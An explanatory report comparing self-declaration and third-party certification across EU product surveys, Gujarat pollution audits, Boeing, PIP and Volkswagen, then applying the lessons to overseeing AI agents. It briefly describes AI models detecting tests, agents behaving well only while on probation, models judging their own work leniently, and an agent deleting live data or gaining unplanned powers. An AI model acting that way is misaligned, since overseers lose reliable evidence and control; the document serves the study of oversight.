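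The TIC Council, which represents companies that sell third-party testing and certification, surveyed self-declared electrical goods in 2022. Its members bought 120 products, including battery chargers, hair dryers, heaters and irons. Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) reports that they picked the products at random from shop shelves in seven EU countries and included both well-known and no-name brands. Every product had a CE mark, and none had a third-party certifier's mark.

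A laboratory with no ties to the TIC Council then tested the 120 products against the safety clauses of European standards, which included requirements for warnings. 85 products failed. Of these, 28 had defects that could cause serious injury, fire or loss of property, and the other 57 had less serious defects.

*15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023) is by Intertek, a certification company. An Intertek employee bought 20 of the products in Stockholm. The 15% in the title refers to all failures, which rose 15 percentage points, from about 56% to 71%. Dangerous failures rose from 17% to 23%. At these rates, a random sample of 120 has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the rise in dangerous failures could be chance.

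OPSS chose 50 popular models in each of 15 product categories, from kettles and dolls to cushions and hair dye, half from online stores and half from shops. It had enough results to report on 14 categories, or 700 models. Of these, 360 met every requirement tested, and 81 of the other 340 had a fault that could cause harm. OPSS didn't separate the results by who had certified the products. It also warns that the sample can't give a national failure rate, because its buyers looked for best sellers.

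The highest failure rate comes from France, where the DGCCRF tested more than 600 products from seven foreign online platforms in 2025 and found that 75% broke EU rules and about 46% were also dangerous (Van Campenhout, 2026). The authority had concentrated on high-risk categories and said the results didn't apply to everything the platforms sold.

The DGCCRF's annual report gives lower figures for a wider set of products. Of the 2,958 non-food products it sampled, 741 were dangerous and another 762 broke the rules in other ways. Of the 820 products from the internet, 303 (37%) were dangerous. A minister's foreword to the report puts the online figure at 45%. The report doesn't explain the difference, but 45% is close to the result for the seven foreign platforms.

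EU countries also test goods jointly. In one project, authorities from eight countries tested travel adaptors. The 2022 report by CASP, the EU programme that coordinated the work, lists 12 recalls, two withdrawals and five orders to stop sales. A later programme, JACOP 2024, covers labels as well as safety. In another kind of joint check, called a "sweep", officials check only what sellers publish online. The 2026 sweep covered nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products, and 42% lacked required information, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026).

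| Survey | Sample | How the products were chosen | Broke any rule tested | Dangerous or potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIC Council, 2022 | 120 electrical goods | At random from shops, excluding goods with third-party marks | 71% | 23% |
| OPSS, 2021–22 | 700 consumer goods | Popular models in 14 categories | 49% | 12% |
| DGCCRF, 2025, all samples | 2,958 non-food goods | Mainly by risk | 51% | 25% |
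| DGCCRF, 2025, foreign platforms | More than 600 goods | High-risk categories | 75% | 46% |
| EU sweep, 2026 | Nearly 1,700 listings | Childcare and gym products | 42% | Not tested |

### Missing labels and dangerous defects

In every survey that tested the goods, far more products broke a rule than posed a danger. In OPSS results, 20 of 50 models of Bluetooth headphones failed, all because their labels lacked details such as a voltage rating or the maker's address. Eight of 50 children's nightclothes failed because of their labels, some of which lacked warnings to keep away from fire, but the fabric passed the flammability tests.

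Button batteries were much worse. All 50 models lacked the required warnings, and 43 came in packaging that failed the tests for child resistance. A child who swallows a button battery can suffer fatal burns to the throat. OPSS tested them against a published specification that the UK government does not recognise for showing legal compliance, so some models that failed may still have been legal. Even so, they were the most serious hazard among the products OPSS described in detail. Children's scooters fell in between, with 64% failing because of missing warnings, weak brakes or steering tubes that could injure a child's fingers.

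A single failure rate can therefore describe very different problems. OPSS cites a 2015 sweep by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which 74% of 1,709 products failed. That is close to the French 75%, but the OECD inspectors examined most of the products only on websites and bought just 141 for closer inspection. On a website, they could spot a missing label but not faulty wiring inside a charger.

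Even when missing information harms nobody by itself, it can make other failures harder to correct. The 2026 sweep checked, among other things, whether each listing named a responsible person in the EU. Without that name, inspectors who later find a dangerous defect may not know whom to order to recall the product.

### How targeting raises the failure rate

Authorities usually look for bad products rather than typical ones. The DGCCRF chooses what to test using consumer complaints, earlier inspections and alerts from other countries. Australia and New Zealand's scheme for electrical goods chooses using incident data, recalls and earlier test results, according to EESS's *Check Testing Report 2022-23* (2026).

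Suppose 10,000 models of charger are on sale and 1,000 are dangerous. Inspectors can test 200. Complaints and past recalls point them to 1,200 suspicious models, 600 of which are dangerous. A year later, better data lets them narrow the list to 800 models, still including all 600 dangerous ones. The table shows the expected result of each way of choosing which models to test.

| Where the 200 chargers come from | Dangerous chargers found | Failure rate |
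|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 models, at random | 20 | 10% |
| The list of 1,200 suspicious models | 100 | 50% |
| The shorter list of 800 | 150 | 75% |

The true failure rate stays at 10% throughout. The failure rate inspectors report rises from 50% to 75% in a year because they got better at their work, but a newspaper could easily report the rise as a collapse in safety.

Something similar happened in France, where the share of dangerous products among online samples rose from 25% in 2023 to 45% in 2025, according to the foreword to the DGCCRF's report. The foreword attributes the rise to targeting sensitive goods such as toys, childcare articles and electrical devices. These figures can't show whether the market also became more dangerous.

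Targeting is still the right policy for removing dangerous goods, since it finds 150 dangerous chargers for the cost of finding 20. An authority that also wants to know the overall rate can test a random sample of the products it doesn't suspect. In the first year of the example, the 8,800 unsuspected models include 400 dangerous ones, or about 4.5%. Weighting each group by its size gives 12% × 50% + 88% × 4.5%, which is the true rate of 10%.

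### Whether self-declaration is to blame

The TIC Council's survey avoids most of this problem because the council's members chose products at random from the shelves. It is good evidence that a CE mark without an outside certificate was a poor guarantee of compliance for the eight kinds of electrical goods it covered. It doesn't show that self-declaration caused the failures, because it left out products with third-party marks and so can't rule out that 71% of those would have failed too.

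According to Nemko, one aim of the study was to learn how different approaches to conformity assessment affect safety. The study couldn't show this because it had no second group for comparison. The TIC Council ran earlier surveys between 2012 and 2017, but neither Nemko nor Intertek gives a failure rate for certified goods from any round.

Even a survey of products with and without certificates could mislead readers about the effect of certification. EU law doesn't require third-party assessment for the electrical safety of household goods like these, so a maker that gets a certificate has chosen to pay for one. Suppose that 5% of careful makers' products are dangerous, compared with 30% of careless makers' products. If all the careful makers and none of the careless ones bought certificates, uncertified products would be dangerous six times as often as certified ones, even if certification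 made no product safer.

A better test would follow the same makers before and after a law required outside testing, as a 2008 US law did for children's products. It would compare them with makers of similar goods that the law didn't affect. If the failure rate fell only among the makers the law covered, the requirement would be a likely cause.

The TIC Council's members would gain business if more goods needed outside certificates, and so would Intertek and Nemko. This gives little reason to doubt the measurements, since the laboratory was independent and used published standards that anyone can apply. The commercial interest matters more for the choice of products and the conclusion readers are likely to draw. Because the survey tested only self-declared goods, it could not have made certification look useless.

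### Untraceable sellers and weak enforcement

Many industry and consumer groups instead mainly blame sellers outside the EU that nobody holds to account. In July 2026, 88 organisations asked the European Commission to make online marketplaces liable for the products they sell, in BEUC's *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* (2026). BEUC is the European consumer organisation, and the other signatories include retail, industry and environmental associations.

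Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers and defends self-declaration, wants minimum criteria to increase the number and quality of checks. It also wants verification of the details that sellers give for their EU representatives, and an EU-wide surveillance authority. Its members stand to gain too, since they would keep the cheaper procedure while their non-compliant competitors faced more inspections.

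On this view, a declaration is worth little if no authority can find the seller who made it. Compulsory certification might not solve this, because a seller willing to put a false CE mark on a charger could also invent a certificate number. Someone would have to check the certificate at the border or before the product appeared on a marketplace.

The French data partly fit this explanation. In 2025, 37% of the products the DGCCRF bought online were dangerous, compared with 20% of its other samples, though similar rules on declarations apply to both. But the authority chose its samples by risk and may have targeted the online ones more precisely.

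Other results suggest that untraceable sellers don't account for all the failures. OPSS found potentially harmful faults in 12% of online purchases and 11% of shop purchases, although its online sample included the websites of supermarkets and high-street chains. The TIC Council's products all came from ordinary shops, whose owners an inspector can easily find, and nearly a quarter were dangerous. Those failures could be due to too few inspections or to makers not knowing how to assess their own products.

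The Commission's own evaluation found several causes. European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of the application of the market surveillance provisions* (2017) examined the previous regulation, which had applied since 2010, and concluded that it was "not fully effective". Among the reasons it gave were:

- Countries differed widely in their resources, inspection powers and penalties, and budgets bore no relation to the size of the market.
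- Authorities rarely restricted a product after another country's authority had acted against it.
- Authorities had trouble contacting businesses abroad, even in other EU countries.
- Border checks hadn't kept up with imports and online sales.
- Many businesses didn't know which rules applied to them.

The last cause doesn't fit either account well. A company that has never heard of a requirement can sign a false declaration in good faith, and a larger fine won't deter it. An outside test before sale would catch the mistake, but clearer guidance might prevent it and costs less.

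The evaluation also concluded that non-compliance had increased between 2006 and 2015. That conclusion rests largely on safety alerts and on restrictions that authorities imposed, and the French summary acknowledges that more alerts could mean better detection. Without random samples from the start and end of that period, nobody can distinguish a rise in non-compliance from better detection.

### The revision of EU product law

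Regulation 2019/1020 replaced the rules that the Commission had evaluated, but the strain on inspectors continued. In a reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) agreed that an unprecedented rise in unsafe and non-compliant imports was heavily burdening market surveillance. CMS's *EU product rules overhaul* (2025) reports that the Commission opened two consultations on November 12, 2025, one on the framework for CE marking and conformity assessment and the other on Regulation 2019/1020.

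Both feed into a planned European Product Act, which also covers the system for writing standards. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), notes that a group of member states expected a single proposal on conformity assessment and market surveillance, with standards handled separately.

A draft EU Product Act would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). The fee would apply to products entering the EU, and customs officers would get new digital tools for spotting non-compliant imports, according to *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026). Both news outlets described the draft on September 10, 2026, and the Commission planned to release the proposal on October 6.

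Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it becomes law, so in December 2026 authorities still work under Regulation 2019/1020. The measures in these reports concern sellers, marketplaces and inspectors, and would make false declarations easier to catch and punish. This is closer to what BEUC and Orgalim asked for than to a general requirement for third-party certification.

### Sampling, tracing and withdrawing agents

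An organisation that lets an agent approve its own actions needs to inspect some of the actions that nobody complained about. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month without review and users report 40 failures, which suggests a failure rate of 0.4%. If a reviewer then checks 300 actions at random and finds nine failures, the estimated rate is 3%. The true number of failures is probably between 160 and 560, in which case users reported at most a quarter of them.

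A sample of that size will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 actions, however harmful it is. The reviewer should therefore also search specifically among deletions, payments and other dangerous actions, and report their failure rate separately.

Tracing a bad action requires a record of which agent took it, which version of the model was running and who had authorised it. If an agent uses an employee's access token, the cloud provider's log will show the employee's account, which can leave investigators unable to trace the agent, much as inspectors can't trace a charger with no address on it. Giving each agent its own credentials would largely prevent this, as long as the agent can't get hold of someone else's.

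Market surveillance authorities can order a product off the market even if its maker stands by the declaration. The equivalent for an agent is the power to revoke its credentials or return its actions to human review without its consent or its developer's. A customer can do this for its own systems. But if one customer discovers that a new version deletes live data, the others will keep running it until someone tells them. Even a warning may not be enough, since European authorities often failed to act on each other's findings despite having a shared alert system. Whoever receives reports of such faults therefore also needs the authority to suspend the version for everyone.

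## Field experiments and case reports on certifiers with a conflict of interest

An outside certifier also has a conflict of interest if the company it judges chooses and pays it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment on 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

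### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order has required Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the state's pollution control board. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

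The researchers and the board moved about half the plants, chosen at random, to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
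- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they were least likely to attract attention. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

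| System | Auditors' readings | Surprise measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to the new system using firms that were already more honest.

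About six months after the last audits, pollution was lower at plants under the new system by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The board was also most likely to punish these plants. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the board was likely to act on them.

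J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports a 28% fall in emissions in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the fall is less certain than that figure suggests, because a few very dirty plants under the ordinary system strongly influenced the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The drop in false reports is more certain, because each reading counts only as within the limit or over it, so extreme values can't distort the result.

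### Which change made the difference

The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and the changes probably depend on one another. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent the readings. Even with back-checks, auditors would gain from a reputation for leniency if plants still chose them. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

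There are some clues about the separate effects. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to what they reported under the ordinary one, though something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at ordinary plants after a recent back-check, which Duflo and colleagues call tentative evidence that the checks had an effect of their own.

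Gujarat has adopted only part of the package. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which helped fund the study, the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. These changes made auditors less dependent on the plants. In 2019, the board's officials were still scrutinising the audit reports themselves, but nobody was rechecking the readings on site to see whether the auditors were telling the truth. The experiment doesn't show how well this reduced version works.

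India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar those with financial or family ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. On December 30, 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting an agency to run the scheme.

### Bias that an auditor doesn't notice

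Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their reports were false, because they reported readings that nobody had taken. A conflict of interest may also bias the judgement of people who are trying to be accurate. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* by giving 139 professional auditors five borderline accounting cases. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting in 29% of cases and the second in 21%.

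The difference is modest, but it appeared without a real client or fee. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction.

In two further experiments, members of the public played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a fictional company. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private valuation and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a figure set by independent experts. In the first of these experiments, the experts valued the company at $14 million. Given the same information, sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. How the agents were paid made no significant difference to this bias, even though some received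 a fixed fee whatever happened to their clients.

The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuations by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. These two estimates add up to only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. In the other experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right.

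Paying for accuracy can make forecasters report what they believe, but the people valuing the company seem to have believed their biased valuations. A $3 reward may have been too small to make anyone think hard, so larger payments could work better. In Gujarat, pay for accuracy probably helped because auditors knew exactly how to improve a report, by going to the plant and taking the measurement. An AI agent estimating its chance of success is more like someone valuing a company, because it has nothing to measure until the task is over.

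An AI model is easier to separate from its role than these people were. Khullar and colleagues found that moving a model's work to a new conversation removes much of the model's leniency toward it. This does not remove a bias that comes from training.

### Telling people about the conflict

Making certifiers declare their interests is easier than changing who pays them, but it can make their advice more biased. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make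 up for the exaggeration.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict may give more biased advice both because they feel entitled to exaggerate after giving a warning and because they expect people to discount what they say. A later direct replication of a related experiment on house-price advice again found more bias when advisers disclosed their conflict, but little effect on the people who received the advice.

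Disclosure has reduced bias in other experiments. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers think they are expected to put clients first, because it reminds them of that norm, but increases bias when they think self-interest is the norm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. They may be right, although Cain is not neutral, having also worked on the original study.

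Even when a certifier honestly discloses a conflict of interest, readers can't work out from the disclosure alone how far to discount the results. One example is the testing of Anthropic's auto mode, which Anthropic ran or commissioned.

### The trouble with studying failures

Most other evidence on conflicted certifiers comes from cases investigated because something had gone badly wrong. A dispute over carbon credits shows the risk of generalising from such cases. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) describes a study that attributes the poor quality of many credits partly to auditors hired and paid by the project developers. Verra, which runs the largest carbon credit registry, objects that the 95 projects studied, out of 2,485 registered, were already known to have overstated their credits.

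Verra's objection is correct, although Verra has an interest in the answer and the other 2,390 projects aren't necessarily sound. Every project in such a sample passed an audit and then failed, so the sample can show how auditors miss problems but not how often. The same limit applies to the cases of Boeing, the PIP breast implants and Volkswagen.

### Boeing staff who certified for the regulator

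The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets companies do some of its certification work under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing has a unit that can approve parts of a design or certify a finished aircraft. The FAA describes the unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA", but Boeing pays its members. When the 737 MAX was going through certification, the unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

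The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it on flights by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, and the crews couldn't recover. The crashes killed 346 people (AP News, *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*, 2025).

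A 2019 review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's safety work independently. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but hadn't updated all its certification documents. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA.

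The House transportation committee's September 2020 report was harsher. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

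This is good evidence that staff can have a duty to a regulator and still fail to tell the regulator what it needs to know. It doesn't show that the FAA's own engineers would have stopped MCAS. The ten-second result stands out now, but in 2012 it was one of a great many test results, and Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts on other safety questions. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training MAX crews needed. The FAA had not delegated that decision, so ending delegation would not have prevented the deception.

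One argument for delegation is that the FAA lacks the staff to do all the work itself. In March 2019, its acting head told the Senate that this would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better than a visiting official can. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective and had contributed to aviation's safety record. That record is impressive, but we can't tell from it whether flying would have been more or less safe without delegation.

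Congress kept delegation and tightened the conditions. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can override a pilot.
- The FAA approves the individuals who act on its behalf.
- Those individuals can contact the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with them face penalties.
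- The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the approval of a critical feature.

Congress strengthened the monitoring and the penalties but, unlike the Gujarat experiment, did not change who pays the certifiers. In February 2024, a panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against members of its certification unit, but that managers could still retaliate through members' pay or furlough ranking.

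### Returning the power to certify finished aircraft

Boeing also lost the narrower power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate when it leaves the factory. The FAA withdrew this power for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. Withdrawing it for the MAX couldn't have corrected the fault behind the crashes, because MCAS was part of the approved design and even a perfectly built MAX would have had it.

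On September 29, 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some of its own aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported comparable findings on production quality whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates. It restored Boeing's authority to issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026.

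Because Boeing and the FAA certified in alternating weeks, the FAA could compare Boeing's work with that of an independent certifier doing the same job in the same factory. Few decisions to extend trust have such a comparison. However, the announcement gives no figures, and Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that its authority depended on the result. Its good behaviour during the trial is therefore weaker evidence of what it will do once the comparison ends. The same problem arises with an AI agent on probation for more autonomy if it can tell that it is on probation.

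A failure in January 2024 supports the FAA's decision to hand final certificates back to Boeing. A panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the four bolts that held it. FAA officials had been issuing every MAX certificate since 2019, but they did not catch the missing bolts at the end of the line, where the cabin wall would have hidden the mistake. The FAA says that handing the certificates back gives its inspectors more time to watch critical stages of assembly, where they could see such a mistake. Its inspectors stayed in Boeing's plants when the FAA allowed the company to increase MAX production in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reports. Because outside inspectors are scarce, issuing final certificates may not be the best use of their time.

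### A notified body that never tested the implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, was one of the world's largest makers of silicone breast implants. For years, it filled many of them with industrial-grade silicone instead of the gel it had declared, and its founder later went to prison for the fraud, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. PIP couldn't certify the implants alone. They were in the EU's highest risk class for medical devices, so a notified body had to examine the design and approve the quality system, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body.

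TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the records of it before the inspectors arrived. The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that more than 16,000 women had had their implants removed by November 2013, though health officials in several countries estimated that the implants weren't toxic and didn't think they raised the risk of breast cancer.

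The case shows that a notified body can approve a design and a set of procedures while the factory makes something else. It is less clear whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed, and judges have disagreed. According to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a French court that ruled against the firm thought a sufficiently thorough inspection could have uncovered the fraud. FDAnews reports that the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned a ruling against the firm, finding that it had no obligation to take samples or test implants already on sale.

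The European Court of Justice (2017) then held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left national law to determine liability to patients, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) questioned whether the ruling had increased the uncertainty. In January 2021, the appeal court in Versailles found that the certifier had not breached its duty of care, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, but four months later the appeal court in Paris found it negligent.

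TÜV Rheinland's defence is that PIP deceived everyone, including health authorities. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* points out that the criminal courts treated the firm as a victim of the fraud. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of complicity, and nothing in the case resembles the invented readings in Gujarat. It is a weaker defence of the certification system, because certifiers need some way to detect fraud.

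The conflict of interest may not have mattered much in the PIP case. If an official had assigned TÜV Rheinland to PIP at random and paid it from a central pool, the same announced visits would probably have missed the same silicone. A surprise visit with a chemical test of a few implants would have been much more likely to find it. The EU later added such checks in its 2017 medical device regulation, which requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the PIP case heavily influenced the regulation.

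### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Volkswagen built its deception into the product, unlike PIP, which hid its fraud from visiting inspectors. In the United States, carmakers test their own vehicles' emissions and submit the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which issues a certificate and repeats some of the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the laboratory test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

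In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that two Volkswagen diesel cars that passed in a laboratory exceeded the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The researchers had driven three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the work, hoping to show that diesel cars could be clean. On the road, the Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit.

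Volkswagen blamed technical problems and, in December 2014, began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in US penalties.

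The case shows that passing a known test can provide almost no evidence about behaviour outside it. An honest, independent laboratory would not have helped, since the cars would have passed there too. The case also shows, as the inspection condition implies, that large potential penalties don't deter a company that expects to escape detection.

In 2011, the European Commission's research centre published road tests in which diesel cars exceeded their emissions limits. Most experts at the time attributed such gaps to an unrealistic laboratory test rather than fraud, and many carmakers' diesels polluted more on the road for reasons that were often legal. The evidence against Volkswagen became convincing only when its cars kept failing after the company said it had fixed them. Even so, the European Parliament's inquiry found in 2017 that authorities had known for years about the gap between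 laboratory and road emissions, and that none had searched for illegal software.

The discovery of Volkswagen's cheating began with a small research project that wasn't looking for fraud, and regulators shouldn't rely on such a chance discovery. Defenders of self-testing can fairly reply that the American system did catch Volkswagen, and that the EPA could never test every model on the road. The EU has required road tests for new car models since September 2017. A manufacturer could in principle design a car to recognise those as well, just as some AI models can tell when they are in a test. Measurements on cars that customers are already driving are harder to anticipate, and European authorities now have to carry out some of these.

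## Outside checks proposed or required for AI agents

The law requires European authorities to measure the emissions of cars already on the road. Almost no law requires anyone to run similar checks on AI agents, and most of the outside checks researchers have designed for them are still proposals.

### Certificates that cap an agent's autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates for AI agents. A developer would give this body a working copy of the agent for private testing and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The body would then run its own tests. If the results supported the case, it would issue a certificate for that level, which other developers and agents could read. If they didn't, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

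The certificate covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and operating environment. A change to any of these can void it, and the developer must then apply again, though the review may be faster for a minor update. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can manipulate a database. The PocketOS agent gained a similar power without anyone installing a tool, so the scheme also depends on software that limits the agent to the tools it had when the outside body tested it.

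To find an agent's level, the tester has it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark on all of them, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a standby user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting the agent's proposals, then by giving advice, and so on until the agent passes. Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, unless the tester starts from a good guess. The result depends on the pass mark, which Feng and colleagues leave open. The same agent might need no help to reach 60% but a lot to reach 95%.

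This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, but an agent that needs help doesn't always ask for it. The private tests would have to check separately whether the agent asks when it needs to. The certificate also doesn't show that the agent is safe at its level. Showing that would take a separate safety case.

### A pass mark in simulation

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) use a pass mark to decide whether a business agent may start work. The company first defines what the agent may do, which rules apply to it and how autonomous it is. A compliance agent, for example, might be allowed to flag a suspicious payment but not to approve a loan. Software then generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry's regulations, and an AI model grades the agent's responses.

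An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios gets a certificate and can go into use. Between 80% and 95%, a person has to approve it first, and below 80% the system blocks it. Any change to the agent's code, its model or the description of the industry voids the certificate, which also expires after a set time. The definition of the certificate doesn't require an independent issuer, so a company could certify its own agent.

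Tuan and Sanyal saw the need for such tests when they ran a customer-screening agent at a Vietnamese bank without letting it make the real decisions. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. They used the simulation to trace the problem to a faulty rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

A single pass rate can hide a failure like that. Each set of scenarios in the researchers' pilot study had 30 items, so an agent could fail one and still be approved, even if that one was the sanctions check. An agent could also be approved by luck. One that fails one scenario in ten on average has about an 18% chance of approval on its first attempt, and about a 46% chance of at least one approval in three attempts with fresh scenarios.

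The pilot tested the scenarios but not the certificates. Tuan and Sanyal require the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but theirs covered only 48.3% of 125 requirements taken from the law. That was well above the 33.1% covered by scenarios built around types of user. Scenarios from a model simply asked to write them covered 41%, and the difference between that and 48.3% could be due to chance. The software that would block a failing agent has been designed but not built.

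### Reliability profiles for financial agents

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a profile for each AI agent that a financial firm uses. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks. Each profile is a claim that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. In one example, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes, but may not merge or deploy them. Its profile lasts for one month, or until there is a material change to the model, tools or controls.

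The claim can have three levels of support:

- At Level 1, software compiles the profile from the firm's own documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent.
- At Level 2, the firm tests the agent in its own environment.
- At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests and signs a report.

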